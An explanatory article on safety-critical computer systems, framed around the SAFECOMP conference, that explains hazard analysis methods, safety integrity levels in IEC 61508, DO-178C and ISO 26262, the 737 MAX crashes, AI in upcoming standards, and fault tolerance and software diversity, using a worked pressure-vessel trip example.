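# SAFECOMP's research on safety-critical computer systems: hazard analysis, standards, formal methods and safety cases

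## The conference, its basic concepts and hazard analysis

SAFECOMP is a yearly international conference on the safety, reliability and security of computer systems. It focuses on safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage the environment. Examples include railway signalling, flight controls, reactor shutdown equipment, infusion pumps and car brakes, all of which now rely on software. Before such a system enters service, the people working on it have to find the ways it could hurt somebody and then show that it is safe enough to use.

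Technical Committee 7 on Reliability, Safety and Security (TC7) of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS) started the conference in 1979, according to SAFECOMP's *38th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2019). The first meeting was in Stuttgart. The conference is still fairly small; KTH (2025), the Stockholm university that hosted the 44th conference, counted around 200 people from over 20 countries. The conference has a single track, so everyone can hear every paper, and SafeComp's *Call for Papers* (2026) invites experience reports from industry as well as research. Springer publishes the proceedings in its Lecture Notes in Computer Science.

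The 45th conference took place in Valencia in September 2026. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) lists eight workshops, 23 papers in the main sessions and 30 position papers. The main papers cover topics such as fault injection in chip designs, coding rules for the Rust programming language and a risk map of Europe's subsea data cables. Judging by their titles and sessions, about half of the main papers concern machine learning, either as the thing to make safe or as a tool.

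EWICS TC7 also wrote guidelines, which later standards cite, at least as recommended reading. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Its part 7, a catalogue of techniques from 2000, is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009). The references on documentation include a 1985 TC7 volume, and those on project management, checklists and formal methods include the three volumes of EWICS TC7's *Dependability of critical computer systems*. Papers from SAFECOMP 1983, 1988 and 1992 are listed nearby. The references are in an informative annex, which nobody has to follow, and they do not prove that the drafters adopted any particular rule.

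### Basic concepts and a running example

Consider a pressure vessel in a chemical plant, with figures chosen for illustration. About once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, something upsets the process and the pressure rises above its normal range. A relief valve should then release the excess, but it fails on 1 demand in 100. The last barrier is a computer called the trip, which reads a pressure sensor and shuts the feed valve when the reading passes a limit. If the trip fails too, the vessel ruptures.

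A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the vessel being above its safe pressure. Part 4 of IEC's standard *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) defines a hazard more loosely, as any "potential source of harm", which would include the compressed gas itself. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A safety function is an action that a system must perform to prevent harm; for example, the trip's safety function is to shut the feed valve. IEC ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event, which is sensible because nobody can test a computer for the general function of keeping people safe.

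A random failure is a hardware failure from wear or chance, such as a corroded spring in the relief valve, and engineers can estimate its rate from the records of many similar valves. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The ISO definitions in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* distinguish the two by probability, since a systematic failure happens with probability 1 once the right conditions hold. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason, such as a frost that freezes two valves on the same night.

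In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that are almost interchangeable in ordinary speech. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years. Suppose a programmer has typed a wrong scaling constant that applies only to readings above 40 bar. The fault has no effect while the pressure stays below 40. When the pressure reaches 45 bar, the computer stores the value 38, which is the error. It then doesn't send the feed valve the command it should, which is the failure. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie continues this chain upwards, because the failure of a part is a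 fault in the larger system that contains it.

An error does not always lead to a dangerous failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (1995) point out in *The SHIP Safety Case Approach*, a SAFECOMP paper, that an error may disappear in the next round of computation, or a protective feature may catch it. Even a failure may be safe, as when a protection system shuts down a healthy plant unnecessarily. That costs money, but a failure to shut the plant down during an excursion may kill people.

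### Why software does not fit the older reliability methods

Reliability engineering developed around parts that wear out. Engineers count failures across many identical parts to estimate a failure rate, and add a second part where the rate is too high. If two relief valves each fail on 1 demand in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000.

Software does not wear out, so, as Bishop and Bloomfield write, "all faults are design faults". A second computer running the same program therefore has the same wrong constant, receives the same 45 bar reading and stays silent at the same moment. It helps if the first computer's power supply burns out, but it does not protect against the programmer's mistake. The natural remedy is a second program written by different programmers, though this has its own difficulties.

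A program's response to a given input is fixed, but Bishop and Bloomfield explain that it can still have a probability of failure because chance affects which inputs it receives. How often it fails depends on the number of its faults, their size and location among the possible inputs, and how often the plant produces those inputs. The trip with the wrong constant may therefore run for decades in a plant that rarely reaches 40 bar but be useless in one that often does. IEC is more cautious about such figures and notes that engineers can usually quantify the hardware part of a system's integrity but usually not the systematic part.

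### HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis

Analysts have to identify a hazard before they can estimate its risk, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is an organised way to identify hazards. It starts from a design, such as a piping or signal diagram, and the intended behaviour of each part. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a team of five or six analysts under a leader, who search for deviations from the design specification and then for their causes and consequences. The team applies a set of guide words to each flow or signal in turn: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than, and often early and late when the system includes computers. Applying "more" to the pressure in the vessel leads the team to the excursion and its causes, perhaps a control valve that has stuck open. Applying "less"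 to the sensor's signal leads them to the case where the trip receives a reading of 38 bar when the actual pressure is 45.

The analysis produces a table of deviations, causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The table contains no probabilities, and its quality depends heavily on who took part. The team considers deviations mostly one at a time and measures them against the design intent. If the intent is wrong, for example because the designers set the trip's limit above what the vessel can withstand, a trip that works exactly as specified shows no deviation.

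Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the components. The analyst divides the system into parts, lists each part's function and the ways it can fail, and traces each failure mode to its effect on the whole system. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, the analyst also scores severity, probability of occurrence and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number between 1 and 125. This calculation is crude, because a catastrophic effect that almost never occurs gets the same number as a harmless one that occurs all the time, if their detectability scores are equal.

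In the FMEA table for the vessel, one row would read "relief valve sticks shut; only the trip remains", and another would read "sensor reads low; the trip does not act". No row would cover both failures together because, as Sulaman and colleagues note, FMEA is restricted to single causes. This is the method's main gap. FMEA is also awkward to apply to software. A valve has a handful of known failure modes, but a program seldom breaks as a valve does. It behaves incorrectly instead, so the analyst has to think up the incorrect behaviours.

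### Fault trees, and what a common cause does to them

A fault tree handles combinations. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst needs a description of the design and a hazard or accident that somebody has already identified. That event goes at the top. Below it the analyst writes the events that would bring it about, joins them with AND where all must happen and with OR where one is enough, and continues downwards to basic events that need no further division. For the vessel the tree looks like this:

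- Vessel ruptures, if ALL of these happen:
  - a pressure excursion occurs
  - the relief valve fails to open
  - the trip fails on demand, if ANY of these happens:
    - the sensor reads low
    - the computer sends no command, through a hardware failure or a software fault
    - the feed valve does not close

The last step is to extract the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that suffice for the top event. One of them is an excursion, a stuck relief valve and a low sensor reading. The tree also gives a number. Let p be the trip's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when an excursion calls on it. If the failures are independent, the rupture frequency is

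0.2 × 0.01 × p = 0.002p per year.

Without any trip (p = 1), the vessel would rupture about once in 500 years. A trip that fails on 1 demand in 100 would reduce the rate to 0.00002 per year, or once in 50,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the two devices fail independently. Suppose that the relief valve and the trip's sensor connect to the vessel through the same nozzle, and that on 1 demand in 1,000 hardened product has blocked it. The valve then cannot vent and the sensor cannot detect the rise in pressure. Each device on its own still fails on 1 demand in 100, and nothing in its records looks unusual. But the blocked nozzle alone gives a rupture frequency of 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 per year, or once in 5,000 years, which is ten times the figure from the multiplication and which no improvement to the program can reduce.

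The third factor should be the probability that the trip fails given that the relief valve has already failed, which is about 0.11 here, not the 0.01 the analyst used. Engineers often express such dependence as a beta factor, which ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines as the fraction of the failure rate due to a single cause that makes parts fail simultaneously. In the example it is one tenth. A fault tree can represent this dependence if the analyst enters the blocked nozzle under both branches. A cut set of three events then shrinks to two, an excursion and a blocked nozzle. But someone has to think of the nozzle first, and the technique offers little help with that.

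In large systems, different people draw up the FMEA tables and the fault trees at different stages, from different drawings, and the results become inconsistent as the design changes. At SAFECOMP 1999, Papadopoulos and McDermid presented a method that joins the two, Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies (HiP-HOPS), and tried it on a brake-by-wire system for cars. The analyst describes each component once, in a local failure model that relates every deviation at its output to internal malfunctions and to deviations at its inputs. For the feed valve, "does not close" would follow from a jammed stem or a missing command; for the computer, a missing command would follow from a crash or a low reading. Software then traces the connections in the design model backwards to build the fault tree. *Engineering failure analysis and design optimisation with HiP-HOPS* describes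 the same principle of building a model of system failure from the system's topology and the local models.

When the design changes, the engineers run the tool again. This makes the analysis more consistent, but they still have to imagine the failures themselves. If nobody has modelled the nozzle as shared by the valve and the sensor, the automatic tree will omit it, just as a hand-drawn one would.

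### STPA

In all three of these older methods, the analyst looks for something that departs from its design. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) attributes to unsafe interactions, possibly without any component failure. In STPA, the analyst treats safety as a control problem.

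Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sets out four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards that matter, and then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what and which feedback comes back. For the vessel it contains the trip and the feed valve, and also the operator, who can bypass the trip during start-up. The third step is to search for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and "shut the feed valve" shows each of them:

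- The trip does not give the command although the pressure is above the limit.
- It gives the command when shutting the valve is itself dangerous, because the equipment upstream has no other outlet and the pressure builds up there.
- It gives the command too late.
- It stops too soon, and reopens the valve once the reading drops, while the cause of the excursion is still present.

In the fourth step the analyst works out loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe control action could come about. For example, the operator might bypass the trip for start-up and forget to restore it because the display does not show the bypass. Every device in this scenario works as designed, and this is partly true of real accidents too. In its account of the Texas City refinery accident, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) lists poorly designed automatic shutdowns, a control board that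 gave operators inaccurate information, and an emergency relief system not designed for a large release of liquid.

STPA produces a set of unsafe control actions and scenarios, from which engineers write requirements such as "the display must show a bypass". It gives no probability, so it cannot replace the fault tree when someone needs to know whether 0.002p is small enough. *FASR*, which introduces a tool to find unsafe control actions automatically, describes most of STPA's steps as manual and therefore slow and prone to error. The fourth step depends on the analyst's imagination, much as HAZOP does, and Thomas gave scenarios a formal structure partly to help new practitioners who get stuck there.

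The third step is limited because the analyst examines control actions one by one, while accidents often involve several. The SafeComp 2026 programme includes a paper on this topic, *Chaining Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, by Petrunti, Deevy, Pantelic, Lawford, Paige and Wassyng. In the vessel plant, a chain might begin when a supervisor orders a start-up too early. The operator then leaves the bypass on for too long, so the trip gives no command.

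### A controlled comparison

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner tested whether STPA finds more than the older methods, fault trees and FMEA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of them new to safety analysis, into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each task followed two hours of training and ended with the group agreeing on a list of software safety requirements.

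| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types found | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and produced nearly twice as many requirements, and the differences in effectiveness and time were statistically significant. However, the experiment provides limited evidence because it compared only nine lists, three for each technique. The first column measures each technique against everything the students reported, as nobody had an independent list of the actual hazards. Its three values add up to exactly 1, so either no two techniques ever led to the same requirement or the count includes duplicates. In both cases the column measures the volume of output, and a long list may still lack a crucial requirement. For the second column,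 the experimenters sorted requirements into types partly with Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour Leveson's method, STPA. Fault trees start from a known hazard, so they are less suited to an exercise in collecting requirements.

In a study with a different design, Sulaman and colleagues found instead that FMEA and STPA gave similar results. They applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system for cars and compared the outcome with an earlier STPA of the same system. The study was qualitative and covered only that system, and its FMEA included software as well as hardware, with interface errors and timing among the causes. An experienced analyst who uses FMEA broadly may therefore get some of the advantage that the students got from STPA.

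## How standards turn risk into requirements

Hazard analysis gives the vessel's engineers a list of ways the trip can fail and an expression for the rupture frequency, 0.002p per year. They still need to know how small p has to be and what they must do to achieve that value with a program, which never wears out. Safety standards cover both points, but their approaches differ considerably between industries.

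### IEC 61508 and the safety lifecycle

Committees in many industries have adapted IEC 61508, the general standard, to their own equipment. The first edition, published in 1998, resulted from more than two decades of work by regulators, companies and standards bodies, according to *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (2024), a talk from the 61508 Association, an industry group. Incidents during the change from hardwired controls to microprocessors prompted that work. The second edition dates from 2010.

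The standard organises the work as a safety lifecycle. In IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition, engineers first define the plant and its boundaries, analyse the hazards and risks, and write the overall safety requirements. They then allocate those requirements. For the vessel, this means deciding how much risk reduction the relief valve provides and how much the trip must add. After that they plan operation, validation and installation, specify the trip in detail, and build, install and validate it. The lifecycle continues through maintenance and modification until the plant closes. People with a set degree of independence from the designers check the work along the way.

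The later phases exist because a well-designed trip can become useless in service, for instance if nobody tests the feed valve. The 61508 Association lists the Buncefield fuel depot explosion and the Texas City refinery accident, both in 2005, among incidents it links to poor management of functional safety.

### From a tolerable risk to an integrity level

Somebody has to decide how often a rupture would be tolerable. IEC does not fix the integrity level of any particular safety function, nor the method for choosing it. Suppose the operator and the regulator settle on 4 ruptures in a million years, or 0.000004 per year. Then

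0.002p ≤ 0.000004, so p ≤ 0.002.

The trip may fail on at most 1 demand in 500. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses one scale for functions that act no more than about once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously, such as a speed limiter on a machine.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
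|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. The trip acts rarely, so its limit of 0.002 makes it a SIL 2 function. But SIL 2 also includes a trip that fails on 9 demands in 1,000, which would allow 0.000018 ruptures per year, more than four times what the operator accepted. The specification therefore has to include the limit as well as the level.

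The answer also depends on the fault tree being correct. If the relief valve and the sensor still share a nozzle, blockages in that nozzle alone cause fifty times the tolerable number of ruptures, and even a SIL 4 trip would not help. The engineers have to separate the two connections first, and the rest of the example assumes they have.

No one may claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system. IEC considers these limits the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present, so a plant that needs a lower figure has to add another barrier.

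Companies have often chosen the level poorly. According to the 61508 Association, they at first left the choice to control and instrumentation engineers and did not involve the process and mechanical engineers who knew the plant. The association mentions research that found safety functions over- or under-engineered, in some cases by as much as 50%. A level set too high tends to stay, because a company has great difficulty persuading a regulator that weakening a safeguard is an improvement.

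### Calculated hardware, prescribed software

For the hardware, engineers calculate p. Suppose that dangerous failures which nobody notices occur 0.001 times a year in the sensor, 0.0002 times in the computer and 0.002 times in the feed valve, and that staff test the whole trip once a year. A failed part then stays undiscovered for half a year on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about half the yearly rate:

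(0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.002) × ½ = 0.0016.

This meets the limit of 0.002. If the plant tests the same components only every two years, the figure doubles to 0.0032. The trip is then still within the SIL 2 band but misses its target.

This sum does not include the program. For systematic failures, which engineers usually cannot quantify, IEC prescribes methods of work. The software part of the 2010 edition, as IEC summarises it, grades techniques and measures by the systematic capability that the software needs. Systematic capability, rated from SC 1 to SC 4, is the degree of confidence, based on the development process, that systematic faults will not cause a function of the corresponding SIL to fail. Tables list the techniques with a recommendation for each level. Semi-formal specification methods, such as state diagrams, are recommended at SIL 2 and highly recommended at SIL 3, where a developer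 who omits them has to explain why.

Someone who meets all the requirements may then treat the target failure measure as achieved. For the trip, the engineers calculate 0.0016 for the hardware, follow the SIL 2 tables for the program, and claim that the whole trip fails on no more than 1 demand in 500.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation assigns software a design assurance level instead of a failure rate. Under DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, the level depends on the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, counts 71 objectives that developers must meet for the most critical software. Lower levels require fewer.

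| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Structural coverage of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the trip contains the rule "if the pressure is above the limit and the bypass is off, shut the valve". One test with high pressure and the bypass off executes every statement. Decision coverage needs a second test in which the valve stays open. Modified condition/decision coverage needs a third, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The two tests in which the valve stays open are then normal pressure with the bypass off and high pressure with the bypass on.

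Developers following DO-178C derive tests from the requirements and use coverage to find code that those tests missed. This would probably catch the wrong scaling constant above 40 bar if the programmer had introduced it, since some test would have to run that code. But if the requirement itself contained the wrong constant, the tester would expect a value of 38 at 45 bar, and the test would pass.

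Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability is how well people could avoid the harm. For example, power steering might pull the wheel sideways by itself on a motorway. The crash may kill (S3), cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on such roads (E4), and fewer than 90% of drivers could hold the lane (C3). In the standard's table, these three ratings correspond to ASIL D.

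Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything less needs only ordinary quality management. If the engineers limit the steering force so that 95% of drivers can hold the lane, controllability improves to C2 and the event drops to ASIL C. This classification does not depend on how often the steering fails. Failure rates are used afterwards as targets for the hardware, and the software again has tables of methods.

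### Railways, nuclear plants and medical devices

Three further standards follow the same general idea, with their own scales.

| Industry | Standard | Covers | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | EN 50716 | Software for signalling and trains | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 |
| Nuclear power | IEC 61513 | Instrumentation and control in new plants and upgrades | Classes 3 to 1, with 1 the strictest |
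| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Software lifecycle | Classes A to C, with C for possible death or serious injury |

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128, which lecture slides from the University of Bremen describe as a specialisation of IEC 61508. The third edition of the nuclear standard (IEC, 2026) allows lifecycles other than the one it illustrates if they satisfy its requirements.

Strict grades are expensive to meet, so developers try to confine them to a small part of the system. *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety-critical software*, by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, explains how IEC 62304 permits this. A developer may split a Class C system into items and keep the highly critical functions in one of them, if physical separation or some other mechanism stops the other items from interfering with it.

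### Do the prescribed techniques work?

A program that follows the SIL 3 tables supports a claim ten times stronger than one that follows the SIL 2 tables. To justify that difference, one would want failure rates from comparable programs developed with and without the additional techniques. IEC instead bases its requirements on experience and judgement from industry. There is a tension between saying that systematic failures generally cannot be quantified and allowing a numerical claim to anyone who has followed the rules. A program's SIL is perhaps better understood as a grade of how carefully it was developed, with a number taken from the hardware.

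Better evidence would be hard to collect. If the vessel has one excursion every five years and its trip fails on 1 demand in 500, the owner would wait 2,500 years on average to see a failure. A manufacturer could pool the records of a thousand plants, but the plants' inputs differ, so the pooled rate may not hold for any one plant.

Defenders of prescriptive standards can cite aviation, where Rushby wrote in 2015 that modern airliners are extraordinarily safe and that no serious incident had been traced to faulty software. This is good evidence that the whole system works, including redundant equipment, trained pilots, maintenance and regulators who closely examine developers' work. It is much weaker evidence for any particular objective in a standard. Nearly all airliner software follows DO-178C or its predecessors, so there is no comparison group, and the record does not show whether level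 A's stricter coverage prevents failures that level B would miss.

Rushby also doubts how far the record carries over to new kinds of systems and new methods. DO-178C permits alternative methods if the developer explains why they meet the objectives, but it gives no explicit rationale for its own methods, so the developer has little to compare an alternative against. Rushby tries to reconstruct the missing reasoning for the reviews of high-level software requirements. Some objectives directly support the main claim, which is that these requirements contain everything in the system requirements and nothing extra. Five others do not, and Rushby suggests that some of these, such as the objective that requirements be verifiable, are there to increase confidence in the reviews themselves.

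Another reply to the objection is that serious failures mostly begin in the requirements, so doubts about coding techniques miss the main danger. Rushby notes that investigators had traced some aircraft incidents to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, a problem outside DO-178C's scope. This supports the reply for aviation, but it doesn't show how common such failures are across industries. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after Rushby wrote, are the clearest example of failures that began in the requirements.

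### The 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the 737 MAX's flight control software. It moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

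The software did what its requirements specified. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it in time. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator but did not reproduce a false angle-of-attack reading, which also triggers a stall warning and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews of the two aircraft had to work out what was wrong while handling these warnings. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its final report of October 2019 that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were incorrect, and that they had allowed the use of a single sensor to pass certification.

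A major effect corresponds to level C in DO-178C. Level A would have added nine objectives and required stricter coverage, but a level A program that reads only one sensor would still act on that sensor's errors. A more severe classification would have mattered much more for the system's design than for its software, because aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing later redesigned the system to compare two sensors.

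In the narrow sense, DO-178C's record still stands after the crashes, but they expose a weakness in the wider system of standards. The industry's own guidelines cover hazard classification, and every later step depends on it. ISO 26262 has the same weakness, because a controllability rating is a prediction of what drivers will do. So does the vessel's trip, because its SIL depends on the estimate of one excursion in five years.

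### The third edition and AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is due for replacement. The final vote on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition was still in development in mid-November. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects it in early 2027. According to IEC, the new part 1 contains more detailed requirements on people's competence and the independence of those who check the work, and distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability its developers have achieved. For software, IEC adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before, and on the offline tools developers use.

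The new edition also addresses AI, through a scheme from the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
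- Class III: no known set of methods achieves it.

Parts of one component may fall into different classes. The C++ libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely Class II or III. The boundary between II and III depends on what methods exist, so the same technology can change class as new methods become available.

A second scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does. A neural network in the trip is level A1 if it controls when the feed valve shuts, and A2 if it only diagnoses faults in the trip. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use during development. A network that runs the ordinary process control, outside the trip, is level C, because it can change how often the trip has to act. If it doubles the excursions to 0.4 a year, the trip's limit falls from 0.002 to 0.001, even though the trip itself has not changed. Level D covers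 AI that cannot affect the safety function because it is sufficiently segregated from it. This is the only level at which the report's example table allows a system to keep learning in service, and the only one at which Class III technology has a recognised route.

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 applies on its own to Class I software, and with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 to Class II. It provides no way to apply the standard to Class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. IEC's summary of the text that went to the final vote includes the clarification on AI but not the wording on the classes, which may have changed since the draft.

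DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes the first part of TS 22440 as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI that helps develop safety functions. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026, and in October *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development. Unless TS 22440 is published first, the third edition will refer developers of Class II software to requirements that are not yet final.

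Railway engineers are more cautious about AI. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to EN 50716, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. In conventional software development, engineers break system requirements down into parts that a reviewer can trace, whereas a trained model learns its behaviour from data. CENELEC is not confident that existing techniques, or those in development, can solve four problems: making the training data complete enough, verifying the trained software, validating that it has learned the right function, and dealing with both adversarial attacks and the absence of causal reasoning.

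In cars, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that the existing standards do not provide that step for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The vessel's engineers could derive 0.002 for the trip because their fault tree contained two other numbers, but the developer of a pedestrian detector usually has no equivalent. ISO/PAS 8800 may be revised, as ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from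 February 2026 for new parts on definitions and general requirements.

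## Fault tolerance, testing and formal verification

The vessel's trip may fail on at most 1 demand in 500, a probability of 0.002. Its hardware, a single sensor, computer and feed valve, accounts for 0.0016 of that, so the program may contribute at most 0.0004. The only evidence about the program so far is that its developers followed the SIL 2 tables. The engineers can add redundant parts, test the program on many simulated demands, or prove mathematically that the code meets its specification.

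### Voting, fail-safe design and monitors

Fault tolerance is design that keeps a system safe or working after a part of it has failed. For example, the engineers might fit three pressure sensors and have the computer shut the valve when at least two of them read above the limit. A single sensor that reads low can then no longer silence the trip, and a single sensor that reads high can no longer shut down a healthy plant. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give the arithmetic for this two-out-of-three voting. If each part fails with probability q, independently of the others, any given pair fails together with probability q². There are three pairs, but adding them up counts the case where all three parts fail three times, so

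P(at least two fail) = 3q² − 2q³.

For the sensors q is 0.0005, and voting reduces their contribution to the trip's failure probability to roughly one in a million. The overall probability falls only from 0.0016 to 0.0011, because the trip still has one computer and one valve. If a tenth of sensor failures have a common cause, such as ice in a shared cabinet, the sensors contribute about 0.00005, nearly seventy times the figure from the formula.

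Fail-safe design makes the likely failures harmless. If a spring pushes the feed valve shut and the trip must supply power to hold it open, a cut cable, a burnt-out power supply or a crashed computer will shut the valve. This does not protect against a computer that runs normally with the wrong scaling constant. It also requires a safe state, which an aircraft in flight lacks. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes Airbus's solution, in which one computer monitors another that runs different software. If the two disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts itself down and another pair takes over.

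A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the main one while it runs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a self-driving car in which a machine-learning channel proposes a manoeuvre, a checker allows or rejects it, and a fallback channel brings the car to a minimal-risk state. The checker can miss a dangerous manoeuvre or block a safe one. The second error is hard to count, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. The count therefore depends on a simulation of what would have happened if the car had not braked.

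### Software diversity

A second computer running the same program has the same software faults as the first. So in N-version programming, several teams write the program separately from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the combined system fails on about three inputs in a trillion.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently. They had programmers write 27 versions of a missile-launch program to the same specification, then ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence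 level. Bishop reports that the programmers tended to make similar mistakes. Some critics objected that the programmers were students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused proponents of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. Later experiments also found dependent failures.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect separately developed programs to fail on the same inputs. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each team's program fails on a random tenth of those and on none of the rest. A single version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but the actual figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times more often, even though the teams never communicated, because the same inputs are difficult for everyone.

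Bishop describes another mechanism, which doesn't require shared difficulty. Suppose the trip shuts the valve if the pressure, the temperature or the liquid level is too high. An error in the pressure calculation that hides a high reading has no visible effect while either of the other conditions is true. If both of those conditions are false in a fraction P₀ of cases, and the internal errors of two versions occur independently with probabilities a and b, the versions visibly fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀. They fail together with probability abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times the product of their separate failure probabilities. If P₀ is a tenth, joint failures are ten times as common as they would be if the visible failures were independent.

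Diversity still reduces failures. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions, the average group of three failed a quarter as often as a single version. In a later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, with better specifications and more testing, the average group failed about a thirteenth as often. Groups varied widely, however. In the NASA experiment, between 60% and 80% of them masked every failure, while a tenth improved on a single version by 20% or less. Bishop concludes that diversity gives the most confidence when the versions are already good, because two correct programs will outvote a faulty one.

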